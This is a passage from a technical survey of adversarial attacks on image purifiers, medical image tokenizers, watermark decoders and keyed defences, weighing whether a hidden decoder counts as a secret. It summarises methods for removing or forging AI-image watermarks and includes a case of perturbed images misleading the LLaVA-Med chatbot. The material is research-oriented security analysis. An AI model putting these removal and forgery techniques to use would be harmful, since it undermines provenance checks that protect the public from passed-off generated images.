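Du and colleagues used checkpointing to attack three kinds of purifier with exact gradients, averaged over 20 runs. They tested DiffPure, an energy-based purifier, and a purifier based on DDPM, a diffusion model with discrete steps. They scored each attacked image on the classifier's average output over 50 purification runs.

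| Purifier | Images and radius | Accuracy in earlier work | Accuracy under BPDA with EOT | Accuracy under exact gradients with EOT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 86.1% | 42.8% |
| DDPM | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.7% | 76.5% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.9% | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| DiffPure with ResNet-50 classifier | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% | – | 22% |
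| DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 classifier | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.4% | – | 34% |

BPDA had defeated PixelDefend but barely affected DiffPure. It computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, which is a poor approximation for DiffPure because adding noise and removing it changes an image considerably. A designer who tested only with BPDA would have reported 86% accuracy, at least twice the true figure.

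Training a stand-in for the defence takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a network to imitate a diffusion purifier and used it for the backward pass. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours, mostly to produce images paired with their purified versions. Another attack on diffusion purification succeeded after two days on two GPUs.

The energy-based purifier lost the most. It runs 1,500 steps of Langevin dynamics, in which each step moves the image x a little towards higher probability and adds noise:

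x ← x − (η²/2) ∇U(x) + η · noise

An HMC step with a single leapfrog move and no accept-or-reject check reduces to this update, so the purifier is closely related to the HMC defence, although it changes pixels rather than latent codes. Du and colleagues retrained the purifier with smooth activation functions for their attack. The earlier figure of 54.9% is for the original version. The fair comparison is between 49.8% and 6.1%, both measured on the smooth version, so nearly all of the purifier's apparent strength came from inexact gradients.

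Exact gradients lowered DiffPure's score on CIFAR-10 from 71% to about 43%. This is close to the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained classifier in 2018, though on different images and a different network. When Du and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, DiffPure scored 78%. The 43% and 78% are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. The samples were also small, with 510 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet.

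DiffPure's original result did not depend on secrecy. Another diffusion defence, GDMP, benefited from something like secrecy because its tests masked the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker. *NADD* describes this masking as unrealistic for a white-box attack.

### Counting successes against a random defence

A weak test usually overstates the strength of the defence, but it can also overstate the strength of the attack. Suppose an altered image fools a randomised purifier in 10% of runs. An attacker who checks once after each of 100 steps and counts any error as a success will almost certainly record one, since the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is 0.003%. The defence would still give the right answer 90% of the time when the same image is submitted once.

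Du and colleagues found a case of this in DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers. Its designers had reported that it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and scored its images over 50 purification runs, accuracy was 61.6%. Chance also affects scores based on a single run per image. In three repeats of one attack on the same 60 images, single-run scores ranged from 48% to 58%, while 50-run scores ranged from 55% to 58%.

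The right count depends on the system. If an attacker can resubmit an image without limit, one successful run is enough, so the stricter count understates the danger.

### Pre-trained generators as purifiers

Purifiers that run their networks only once are easier to test. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, built one from existing generators with several layers of codes: StyleGAN2, combined with a separately trained encoder, and NVAE. The defence encodes the image, draws a random code for each layer, and mixes the two:

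new code = (1 − α) · image's code + α · random code

Each layer has its own α. In the simplest scheme, the upper layers use a low α to preserve the overall content, and the lower layers use a high α to replace the fine detail, where an adversarial change is likely to be. If the image's code is 1.0 and the random code is 0.2, an α of 0.25 gives 0.8 and an α of 0.9 gives 0.28. The decoder then produces a cleaned image for the classifier.

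Serez and colleagues gave the attacker complete access, including to the purifier. The computation has no long loop, so ordinary backpropagation works. They used two standard attacks that look for the smallest successful change and averaged the gradients over 32 runs, or as many as their hardware allowed. They added AutoAttack in a supplement.

The comparison used attacks on 100 images for each of three tasks, which were telling men from women, recognising 100 people and sorting cars into four types. The defence was about as robust as purifiers whose autoencoders were trained for the purpose, but one of those, ND-VAE, generally did better at recognising people and sorting cars. On the first task, an adversarially trained classifier did best against the two main attacks but failed against AutoAttack.

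Secrecy can't explain any of these results, because the StyleGAN2 models were public and Serez and colleagues published the NVAE they had trained. A decoder-based defence can therefore offer some protection even when the attacker has the decoder. How much protection it offers is less certain, given the small samples and the limits on averaging.

### Retrained image tokenizers

A discrete image tokenizer is an autoencoder that rounds its latent codes. The encoder outputs a grid of vectors, a quantiser replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and the decoder turns these entries back into an image. A classifier can read either the decoded image or the rounded codes. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) tested four public tokenizers on chest X-rays and on photographs of retinas and skin lesions.

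They scored the diagnoses by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5, and a score of 0 means the classifier ranks every pair in the wrong order.

One attack needs only the public tokenizer, not the classifier or the correct diagnosis. It pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible past the points where the rounding changes. Another attack is computed through the encoder, quantiser, decoder and classifier to cause a wrong diagnosis. The table gives average scores at a radius of 2/255 for classifiers that read the decoded image.

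| Tokenizer | No attack | Attack on the codes only | Attack through decoder and classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.901 | 0.005 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.923 | 0.000 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.921 | 0.000 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.000 |

Attackers who ignored the decoder did hardly any damage here, and those who used it did as much as possible. But those who used it also had the classifier and the correct labels, and the table doesn't separate the effects of the three, so these results don't establish that hiding the decoder works as a defence. Hiding it also doesn't protect a product that reads the codes directly. With a classifier of this kind, the attack on the codes reduced MedITok's score from 0.919 to 0.239. The attack also misled LLaVA-Med, a medical chatbot that uses MedITok to read images. Of 99 simple questions about the type of image or body part that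 the chatbot had answered correctly before the attack, it answered only 1% correctly at radius 8/255.

To make the tokenizers more robust, Loughzali and colleagues then retrained encoders to give clean and attacked images the same codes, and decoders to produce plausible images from attacked codes. In static tests, which reuse images computed against the original tokenizer, the retrained systems scored between 0.858 and 0.996 on decoded images. When BPDA targeted the retrained system, with the identity in place of the rounding, scores fell to about zero for every tokenizer except FSQ. FSQ, which rounds each number to fixed levels and has no learned list, still scored between 0.014 and 0.781 on two of the three image collections.

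Loughzali and colleagues attribute the high static scores to obfuscated gradients. A simpler explanation is that the static attacks aimed at the wrong target. Retraining adds no new rounding step, and the tokenizers scored about zero even before retraining when the attack aimed at the diagnosis. A retrained encoder scored between 0.800 and 0.915 against fresh attacks with the goal it had trained against, but failed against attacks with a different goal. Their defence tests used only 128 images per collection, but a drop from above 0.85 to zero is too large to be due to chance.

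The static attacker had the public tokenizer but not the retrained networks, so in a sense these were tests of a hidden decoder. Measuring how much hiding the decoder helps would require computing the attack on the diagnosis with the public networks and testing the resulting images on the retrained networks.

### What hiding the purifier would add

BPDA works with a crude gradient, but its forward pass has to go through the real defence. An attacker without the decoder can't run that pass on his own computer, so he has to use a substitute for both the forward and backward passes. This approach failed completely against PixelDefend, but the substitute there was the identity function, which amounts to ignoring the defence. A trained substitute decoder is much closer to the original, so the PixelDefend result is a poor guide to how the attacker would do. Carlini and Wagner used substitutes for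 both passes against MagNet and nearly always succeeded.

If the system returns the cleaned image, the attacker can use the owner's system to run the forward pass. He submits his current image, receives the cleaned one, and, if he has the classifier, computes its gradient at the cleaned image. With 100 steps and 20 runs per step, this takes 2,000 queries per image, compared with about 78,000 for measuring every pixel separately on a defence without randomness. The attack would work less well on a purifier that changes the image a lot, because the attacker would still be treating the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass. DiffPure kept 86% accuracy against an attack that did this.

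An attacker without the purifier cannot compute exact gradients through the chain. In tests by Du and colleagues, exact gradients cut the energy-based purifier's accuracy under attack from 50% to 6%. Hiding a purifier could therefore help a lot against an attacker who has no good substitute, but the defence would fail almost completely once the file leaked.

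## Watermark decoders, which are hidden on purpose

Companies that run image generators can add an invisible watermark to every picture so that they can recognise it later. They usually keep the network that reads the watermark, also called a decoder, on their own servers. Unlike a VAE's decoder, it makes the decision that the attacker wants to change, as a classifier does. But researchers have attacked the same watermarks with and without access to the decoder, so their results are evidence of what hiding a decoder achieves.

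### How a learned watermark works

A learned watermark uses two neural networks. The encoder takes an image and a message, which is a string of bits, and returns an image that looks the same. The decoder takes an image and returns an estimate of the message. Developers train the two together so that the marked image stays close to the original and the decoder recovers the right bits. During training they usually compress, blur or add noise to the marked image before decoding it, so that the message survives ordinary editing. HiDDeN, from 2018, established this design.

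A decoder returns a string of bits for any image, marked or not. The owner compares that string with the correct message and counts the image as marked if enough bits match. *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested two video watermarks with 96-bit messages and set the threshold at 67 matching bits. In an unmarked video, each bit should match by chance about half the time, and 96 coin tosses give 67 or more heads less than once in 10,000 tries.

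Attackers may want to remove a watermark, for example to pass off a generated picture as a photograph, or to forge one, so that a company gets blamed for a picture its model didn't produce. If 67 of a watermark's 96 bits must match for it to be detected, an attacker has to change at least 30 bits to remove a watermark whose bits all match. Forging one takes only about 19 changes, because about 48 bits already match by chance.

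With the decoder D, both are ordinary adversarial attacks. The attacker looks for a change e within the attack radius that makes D(x + e) match the message in as few bits as possible, or in as many as possible. D is usually a single network that runs once, so he can compute exact gradients without the obstacles of a long sampling chain. Without D, he doesn't know which of the many invisible changes to an image would affect the message.

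### What each level of access is worth

*Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compares two learned watermarks, TrustMark and Video Seal, with Broken Arrows, a 2008 watermark that uses no neural networks. The Broken Arrows detector splits an image into wavelet coefficients, each of which describes detail of a certain size and location. It combines 60,492 of these into a vector of 128 numbers and checks whether the vector points close enough to one of 50 secret directions. Two random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the detector can accept any vector within about 62 degrees of a secret direction and still have a false-alarm rate of one image in a million, the rate Gesny and Giboulot chose.

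The key consists of the secret directions and the secret method for combining the coefficients. The owner can publish everything else. Gesny and Giboulot point out that learned watermarks have no such key, so anyone who gets the detector can easily erase or copy the watermark.

They marked 200 photographs with each method and scaled all three watermarks to the same strength, a typical change of 2 of the 255 brightness steps. They turned the learned decoders into detectors that only answer yes or no. Then they measured how much an attacker has to change a marked image to erase the watermark, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If d is the root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1,

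PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(d)

in decibels (dB), so a PSNR that is 20 dB lower means a change ten times as large. The table converts the results into brightness steps.

| What the attacker has | Change that erases TrustMark or Video Seal | Change that erases Broken Arrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full knowledge, including the key of Broken Arrows | about 0.25 steps (60 dB) | about 2.5 steps (40 dB) |
| Yes-or-no answers to 2,000 queries | five to six times smaller than for Broken Arrows | the larger change |
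| No detector, but a score of image quality to steer by | Video Seal is the hardest to erase if the attacker accepts changes above 4.5 steps | hardest to erase with changes up to 4.5 steps (35 dB) |
| No detector and no feedback | at least 8 steps (30 dB) | at least 8 steps (30 dB) |

Hiding the decoder makes the learned watermarks much harder to attack. An attacker with full knowledge needs a change of about a quarter of a step, which is like altering one pixel value in 15 by one step. An attacker with no feedback needs a change about thirty times as large. For Broken Arrows, the change is only about three times as large, even though Gesny and Giboulot also gave the fully informed attacker the key.

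The factor of thirty probably overstates the value of secrecy. The attackers without feedback used compression and generative models to alter the image but didn't train a substitute for the hidden decoder. Carlini and Wagner's success against MagNet suggests that a substitute might have reduced the changes needed.

The study also doesn't show that Broken Arrows is the better watermark in general. Gesny and Giboulot left out cropping, rotation and other geometric edits, which learned watermarks typically handle. They tested only detection, whereas TrustMark and Video Seal are designed to carry long messages.

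In *VideoMarkBench*, Jiang and colleagues tested removal on 1,350 videos from three generators (Stable Video Diffusion, Sora and Hunyuan Video), and also tested forgery on real videos. When the attacker had access to the decoder, both attacks had a 100% success rate against all three watermarks (REVMark, StegaStamp and VideoSeal), even with small changes to the videos.

This test excludes a fourth watermark, VideoShield, because its detector runs a diffusion model backwards, and computing gradients through it took too much memory. VideoShield may still be vulnerable to such an attack, since diffusion purifiers posed the same problem until researchers used checkpointing to save memory.

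Forgery needed much smaller changes than removal. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training, which prepares the networks against removal but largely omits forgery. Bits that match by chance may also contribute.

Without the decoder, this order reversed. Attackers who could only query the detector still removed watermarks if they had enough queries, but were much less successful at forging them. Ordinary edits such as strong compression removed some watermarks and produced almost no forgeries. Against these attackers, hiding the decoder therefore protected better against forgery than against removal.

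The owner's rule for combining frames also affects how hard the watermark is to remove or forge. If a few marked frames are enough for the whole video to count as marked, an attacker has to spoil nearly every frame to remove the watermark but alter only a few to forge it. Requiring a majority of frames to be marked made forgery hardest.

### Whether the decoder stays secret

In *MetaSeal*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) assume that a forger knows the watermarking algorithm and has some marked images, but doesn't have the parameters of the encoder or decoder. They consider this reasonable because developers usually publish their algorithms but run the networks as cloud services. The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Kuzina and colleagues' VAEs, because a watermark's owner can keep the decoder on a server and still offer detection to customers.

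But *MetaSeal* also lists dishonest verifiers among the possible attackers. If a social network or news agency checks images with its own copy of the decoder, anyone there with access to that copy has what a white-box attacker needs.

In *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) assume that the encoder stays private but that the attacker may have the full decoder, for instance through a leak from a third party. Their method, AdvMark, mainly retrains the encoder so that marked images lie further from the point where the decoder would misread them. It changes the decoder only when this isn't enough, because training a decoder on attacked images tends to make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy under adversarial attack improves by up to 46%. However, retraining the encoder can help only against removal,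 not forgery, because a forger starts with an image that the encoder has never processed.

An attacker may be able to evade a watermark without a leak. In *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who knows the watermarking method but not the secret key or message, and who prepares the attack on their own computer with an openly available image generator. This attacker evaded all five watermarks tested, cutting detection to 6.3% or less with no visible loss of image quality. Preparing the attack took under an hour on one graphics processor. The researchers counted a watermark as detected if an unmarked image would match as well less than 1% of the time. This threshold is lenient to the owner, so a stricter one would have made evasion easier.

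The attacker in *Robust Watermarks Leak* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has even less access, with just one marked image, no way to query the system, and no knowledge of its encoder or decoder. Ba and colleagues still report an average success rate of 87% for removal and 85% for forgery. They argue that a watermark can survive compression and noise only if the encoder repeats the message or embeds it strongly, which leaves patterns that a general-purpose vision network can detect. Making a watermark more robust to ordinary editing may therefore make it easier to copy.

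The averages combine very different results. In one set of photographs, forgery succeeded every time on three watermarks but only 18% of the time on RivaGAN. The results also depend on low detection thresholds, which required only 57% to 63% of the bits to match. For StegaStamp, *VideoMarkBench* required 84%, while Ba and colleagues required 57%. A low threshold makes forgery easier and removal harder, so forgery might succeed considerably less often against an owner who sets a higher threshold to limit false alarms.

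Ba and colleagues tested seven publicly available watermarks, not commercial systems, and their attack worked poorly on Tree-Ring, which shapes the image while the generator produces it. Their results still show that hiding the decoder isn't enough if the marked images reveal the watermark.

### Detectors that anyone can run

Watermarks are more useful if journalists, platforms and ordinary users can check them. But if anyone can run the detector on their own computer, so can an attacker, who can then compute its gradients. The owner can instead offer detection as a service, which doesn't give away the gradients, but users then have to trust the service's answers, and an attacker can learn from those answers too.

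*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and two universities, states that all known industry watermarks restrict detection to trusted users because releasing the detector would weaken security. Google has since widened access to the detector for its own watermark, SynthID. In November 2025 it began letting Gemini app users check images through a service that does not give them the decoder.

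Many research watermarks are fully public. All seven that Ba and colleagues attacked are openly available, and three of the five that Lukas and colleagues tested are default options in the public code for Stable Diffusion. Gesny and Giboulot computed gradients through the detectors of TrustMark and Video Seal. An owner who uses one of these watermarks with its published networks has no hidden decoder.

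The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The first draft of the related code of practice, from December 2025, asked providers to offer a free interface or a public detector for checking content. A provider could meet that request with an interface that lets the public check images while the decoder stays on its servers.

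Cryptographers solved a similar problem with digital signatures. The owner signs data with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key but can't use that key to make new signatures. The C2PA standard attaches records signed this way to image files. These records are infeasible to forge without the secret key, but they are easily lost when someone converts or shares the file.

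Fairoze and colleagues asked whether a watermark could combine the security of a signature with the robustness of a learned watermark. Their simplest scheme hides the signature in the last bit of each colour value and signs only the remaining bits. A value of 137, for example, becomes 136 if the signature bit is 0 and stays 137 if it is 1. Both give 68 when halved and rounded down, so hiding the signature doesn't alter the data it covers. Anyone can check this watermark and nobody can forge it without the key, but ordinary compression destroys it.

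To make the watermark robust, they sign a description of the image that survives editing. The owner marks an image in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns the image into a short vector, which should be nearly the same for images that look alike.
2. The owner signs this vector with the secret key.
3. A learned watermark hides the vector and the signature in the image.

To check an image, anyone can decode the vector and the signature, verify the signature with the public key, and compare the decoded vector with the embedding of the image they received.

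Fairoze and colleagues prove that this scheme can't be forged if its parts are secure, even by an attacker who has the watermark's encoder and decoder, the embedding model and everything else except the secret key. To make an unrelated image pass the check, the attacker would have to either produce a valid signature on a vector the owner never signed, which would break the signature scheme, or reuse a signed vector by finding a different-looking image with almost the same embedding. The proof assumes that both are infeasible. The watermark also survives any edit that both the hidden message and the embedding survive.

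Fairoze and colleagues found that no embedding model they tested was secure enough. They took pairs of images, some of which were edited copies of each other, and measured how well each model told copies from unrelated images. One of the best, SSCD, scored an AUC of 0.986 on clean images. After a basic attack with a radius of 4/255, its score fell to 0.057, meaning it nearly always rated unrelated images as more alike than copies. Another model, DINOv2, was noticeably more resistant, but an attacker could still break it. Better models showed a weak tendency to be more resistant, so there is some hope that future models will be more secure.

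Apple had a similar problem in 2021 with NeuralHash, an embedding model for recognising known images of child abuse. Apple stored the model on users' devices, and researchers soon found ways to give different images the same hash.

The scheme also needs a watermark that can hold a long message. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, and the embedding takes more, but TrustMark can carry at most about 200 bits. Fairoze and colleagues expect developers to solve this, for example by storing the data in an online database and hiding only a reference to it, although checking would then require the database to be available.

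*MetaSeal* gets around the limit by hiding in the image a QR code that contains a 512-bit signature and an AI-written caption. It recovered the code perfectly on two collections of photographs. The signature covers the caption, so an attacker can't change the caption without the secret key. But the attacker might be able to move the whole code to another picture that fits the same caption, or alter a picture so that the captioning model describes it wrongly. Zhou and colleagues report that *MetaSeal* resists adaptive forgery, but its security still depends partly on a neural network.

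Neither scheme prevents removal. According to Fairoze and colleagues, an attacker with full access can remove every watermark they know of without spoiling the image. *MetaSeal* treats removal as the lesser problem, on the grounds that a missing watermark does less harm than a false accusation. That is reasonable for a company protecting its reputation, but not for a platform trying to find generated images.

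### Guarantees that hold when the decoder is public

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group behind *VideoMarkBench*, guarantees some protection against removal and forgery even if the attacker knows everything, including the message. Its method adds random noise to many copies of the image, decodes each copy, and calculates the share of bits that match the message. The detector uses the median of these shares.

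A small change to the image has little effect on the range of noisy copies, so it can't move the median far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has a Euclidean length below R, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original shares:

Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and R = 0.1, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose the detector requires 83% of the bits to match. If the 16th percentile for a marked image is 85%, no change shorter than 0.1 can remove the watermark. If the 84th percentile for an unmarked image is 60%, no such change can forge it. In contrast to the theorem for the HMC defence, this gives a definite result for a particular attack size.

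However, the guaranteed size is small. Each test image has 49,152 values (128 by 128 pixels in three colours). If these run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.1 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about a tenth of a brightness step. A change of 8 steps to every value, which is a common attack radius, has a length of about 7.

The main tests used 10,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. With those settings, the guarantee can't extend beyond a length R of about 0.32, because a larger R depends on percentiles too extreme to estimate from 10,000 samples. Adding more noise would extend the range only up to a point, because the decoder misreads more bits as the noise increases.

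The method still helped outside the guaranteed range. When Jiang and colleagues compressed marked images to JPEG quality 20, the original detector missed up to a quarter of them, while the new one missed almost none. The new detector also did better against larger changes by white-box attackers who took the added noise into account. Cropping and rotation generally fall outside the guarantee because they tend to change pixel values by much more than it allows.

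## When a hidden component counts as a secret

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system may rely on a secret key but not on a secret design. The hidden-decoder assumption is therefore acceptable only if a trained decoder can serve as a key.

### What makes a good key

A good key meets four conditions:

- It is random, so nobody can work it out from public information.
- It is hard to guess. A 64-bit key has about 18 billion billion possible values, and someone who tried a million per second would need almost 600,000 years to get through them. A guess that is nearly right is no help.
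- It is cheap to replace. The owner can draw a new key and carry on with the same system.
- It is the only thing that has to stay hidden.

An attacker who lacks the decoder only needs a network that does roughly the same thing, and the encoder and the training data largely determine what the decoder does. Hiding the weights is therefore less secure than hiding a key of the same length. A decoder with a million weights of 32 bits each takes up 32 million bits, which nobody could guess, but the attacker doesn't need to recover those exact weights.

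An approximate copy of the decoder is also useful to an attacker. In the linear model used earlier, an attacker whose substitute decoder points 26 degrees away from the true direction still achieves nine-tenths of the full effect. By contrast, decrypting a message with a cipher key that has one wrong bit normally produces gibberish.

Replacing a leaked decoder does little good. If the owner trains a new one for the same encoder on the same images, it will approximate the same average images, so the leaked copy remains an excellent substitute. To make the leaked copy useless, the owner would also have to change the encoder and then adapt every product that uses its codes.

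Besides hiding the decoder, the owner has to keep attackers from getting suitable training images, which is hopeless for handwritten digits or faces. Every machine that runs the defence also needs a copy of the decoder, which makes it harder to keep secret, although the same is true of keys that many machines need.

### Image transforms with a secret key

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) describes an attempt to build a real key into an image classifier. The defence divides an image into blocks and shuffles the pixels in each block in an order set by the key. The classifier learns from shuffled images. The attacker may know everything except the key, and there are many possible keys, since even 16 pixels can be arranged in about 21 trillion different orders.

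AprilPyone and Kiya tested three adaptive attacks: undoing the shuffling with a guessed key, averaging gradients over 30 keys, and training a substitute classifier with the attacker's own key. They reported that the defence remained robust.

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke it without looking for the key. Write u for the secret transform and f for the classifier, whose weights the attacker has. He trains a network h to take the place of u by minimising

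E[ cross-entropy( f(h(x)), y ) ]

over training images x with labels y, while keeping f fixed. The network h doesn't have to resemble u. It only has to turn images into something that f classifies correctly. The attacker then computes ordinary gradients through h and f. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, this attack, called Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), reduced the shuffling defence's accuracy from 97% to zero. The huge number of keys made no difference, because the attacker never had to guess one.

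Rusu and colleagues also designed a keyed defence of their own, LINAC. Its key is a 64-bit seed for a random number generator, and it processes each image in three steps:

1. The seed determines the initial weights of a small network and the order in which the network will see the pixels.
2. The program trains this network on the one image, so that it outputs a pixel's colour when given the pixel's coordinates. It stops after ten passes, before the match is exact.
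3. For each pixel, the program records the activations of a middle layer and gives these to the classifier instead of the colours.

Every image starts from the same initial weights, so the classifier can compare the activations of different images. It reaches 93% accuracy on clean images.

The attacker knows the method, the training images and the classifier's weights, but not the seed. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random seeds, each on 100 images. Average accuracy was about 30%. The best seed reached 57%, but much of that lead is probably luck, because they tried so many seeds on so few images. They then computed altered images in several other ways and tested them on the real system.

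| How the attacker computes the altered images | Accuracy at radius 8/255 | Accuracy at Euclidean length 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with the attacker's own seeds | 76% | 83% |
| Ten classifiers with a LINAC variant that reconstructs the image, using BPDA | 51% | 72% |
| One classifier with adversarial training | 39% | 72% |
| 23 classifiers of all these kinds, plus an ordinary one | 37% | 68% |
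| Trained replacement for the transform (PBA) | 35% | 61% |

No published attack seems to do better against LINAC, but that is weak evidence of security, since the shuffling defence also looked robust until PBA. Rusu and colleagues don't claim that the classifier is robust. At radius 8/255, its 35% accuracy is already below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 for an adversarially trained classifier, which doesn't depend on any secret.

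LINAC's key is a random seed that is hard to guess, but replacing it requires training a new classifier. The classifier works properly only with the seed it was trained with.

### Random numbers drawn at run time

The HMC defence and diffusion purifiers draw fresh random numbers for each image and never have to store them, so an attacker can't steal them in advance. But attackers have repeatedly beaten randomised defences without knowing the random numbers, by averaging gradients over many runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT).

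Averaging works because a system that draws new numbers for every image has to classify ordinary images correctly whatever the numbers are, so its answers can't depend much on them. In practice, attackers have often found altered images that fool such a system on most draws, though this reasoning doesn't prove that they always can.

A classifier can depend completely on a fixed key, which may be why averaging over 30 keys failed against the shuffling defence. But the owner then has to retrain the classifier to change the key. A cipher avoids this conflict because the receiver uses the key to undo what the sender did with it. A classifier can't do the same because its images come from people who don't have a key.

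Fresh randomness still makes attacks more expensive, especially for an attacker who can only query the system.

### Replacing a model after a leak

In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker will steal the deployed classifier, and that the owner will notice and deploy a new version. The attacker keeps every stolen version, with all its parameters, and uses the stolen versions to attack the new one.

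Retraining with a new random seed doesn't help much, because models that learn from the same data tend to have the same weaknesses. Ding and colleagues therefore add different artificial images to each version's training data. They choose a point far from the real images in the space of the network's internal features, generate images with features close to that point, and label them as the class they want to protect. Each version then learns some irrelevant features that the others lack. They trained 50 candidates and built a sequence of eight versions, each time picking the candidate that was hardest to fool with attacks computed on the versions already chosen.

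The artificial images barely reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 92.1% to 91.4%. Images that fooled one version fooled another only 19% of the time on average. But an attacker who has stolen several versions can combine them. Attacks computed on all seven earlier versions succeeded against the eighth 75% of the time. Adding an input filter that recognises attacks computed on stolen versions reduced this to 22.5%.

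Ding and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may be possible. Their attacker works from the stolen versions, and might do better if he also trained some of his own, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet. The method also fails if the owner doesn't notice the leak.

An owner could try something similar with decoders by adding artificial images to the training data. But this would mainly change how the decoder handles the codes for those images. For ordinary codes, the new decoder would still be close to the leaked one.

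### The case for keeping attackers guessing

The best evidence in favour of obscurity comes from Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes an altered image on his own model, the surrogate, and then submits it to the target. They ran nine attacks on a collection of 181 models, some defended against adversarial images and some not. The table gives the average error rates they report.

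| Images | Target | No attack | Attack with undefended surrogate | Attack with defended surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

On average, attackers do better when their surrogate matches the target in whether it has a defence. The defences don't need to be the same, and a more robust surrogate isn't consistently better. So just knowing that the target has a defence helps an attacker.

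To find out how useful, Fenaux and colleagues set up a game in which the defender chooses a defended or an undefended model and the attacker chooses a surrogate. The attacker wants the error rate to be high and the defender wants it to be low. These are the error rates for one of the better attacks, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
| --- | --- | --- |
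| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to announce his choice will pick the defended model. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender can keep his choice secret, he does slightly better by sometimes using the undefended model, which catches out an attacker with a defended surrogate. His best probability q of doing so makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

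58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy improves the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. It helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy improved the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

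Even this small benefit doesn't require a secret policy. In the open version of the game, Fenaux and colleagues let the defender announce only a definite choice. If he instead announced that he uses the undefended model 21.5% of the time, and hid only which model is running now, the attacker would still get 36.07% with either surrogate. The defender can therefore publish everything except the result of a random draw, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows him to hide.

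Hiding part of a defence gives more protection when attackers guess badly about what is hidden. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM raised the error rate of defended models from 12.3% to 29.5% with a defended surrogate, but only to 15.7% with an undefended one. The best attack with a defended surrogate added 17.19 percentage points to the error rate, 3.73 times the 4.61 points added by the best attack with an undefended surrogate. On ImageNet the factor was 2.15. Researchers had usually tested transfer attacks with undefended surrogates, so they had considerably underestimated the danger. Testing the HMC defence only with attacks on the bare encoder could also lead them to underestimate it, because those attacks ignore the defence too.

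### The case for openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, agree that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on this. An owner who relies on secrecy may believe the system is much safer than it is, and outsiders can't find flaws or help fix them in a system they can't examine.

Companies such as AOL and Netflix released user data with names removed, believing this would protect people, but researchers then identified individuals in it. These published attacks made organisations more cautious, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a dataset reveals about any one person. Work on adversarial defences has followed a similar pattern. Because designers had described their defences openly, Athalye and colleagues could show that seven of them relied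 on obfuscated gradients.

Owners can be open without publishing everything. Hall and colleagues recommend deciding case by case what to disclose and to whom, and note that security researchers usually report a flaw privately before they publish it. They also point out that in AI, unlike in most security work, the system can reveal private data it was trained on. The owner of a decoder trained on medical scans may therefore have a good reason to withhold it, to protect patients' privacy, but that doesn't make the decoder a secret that a defence can rely on.

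### What a general theorem implies for hidden parts

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable classification task admits at least one of three things. They define each as an exchange between two players, Alice and Bob:

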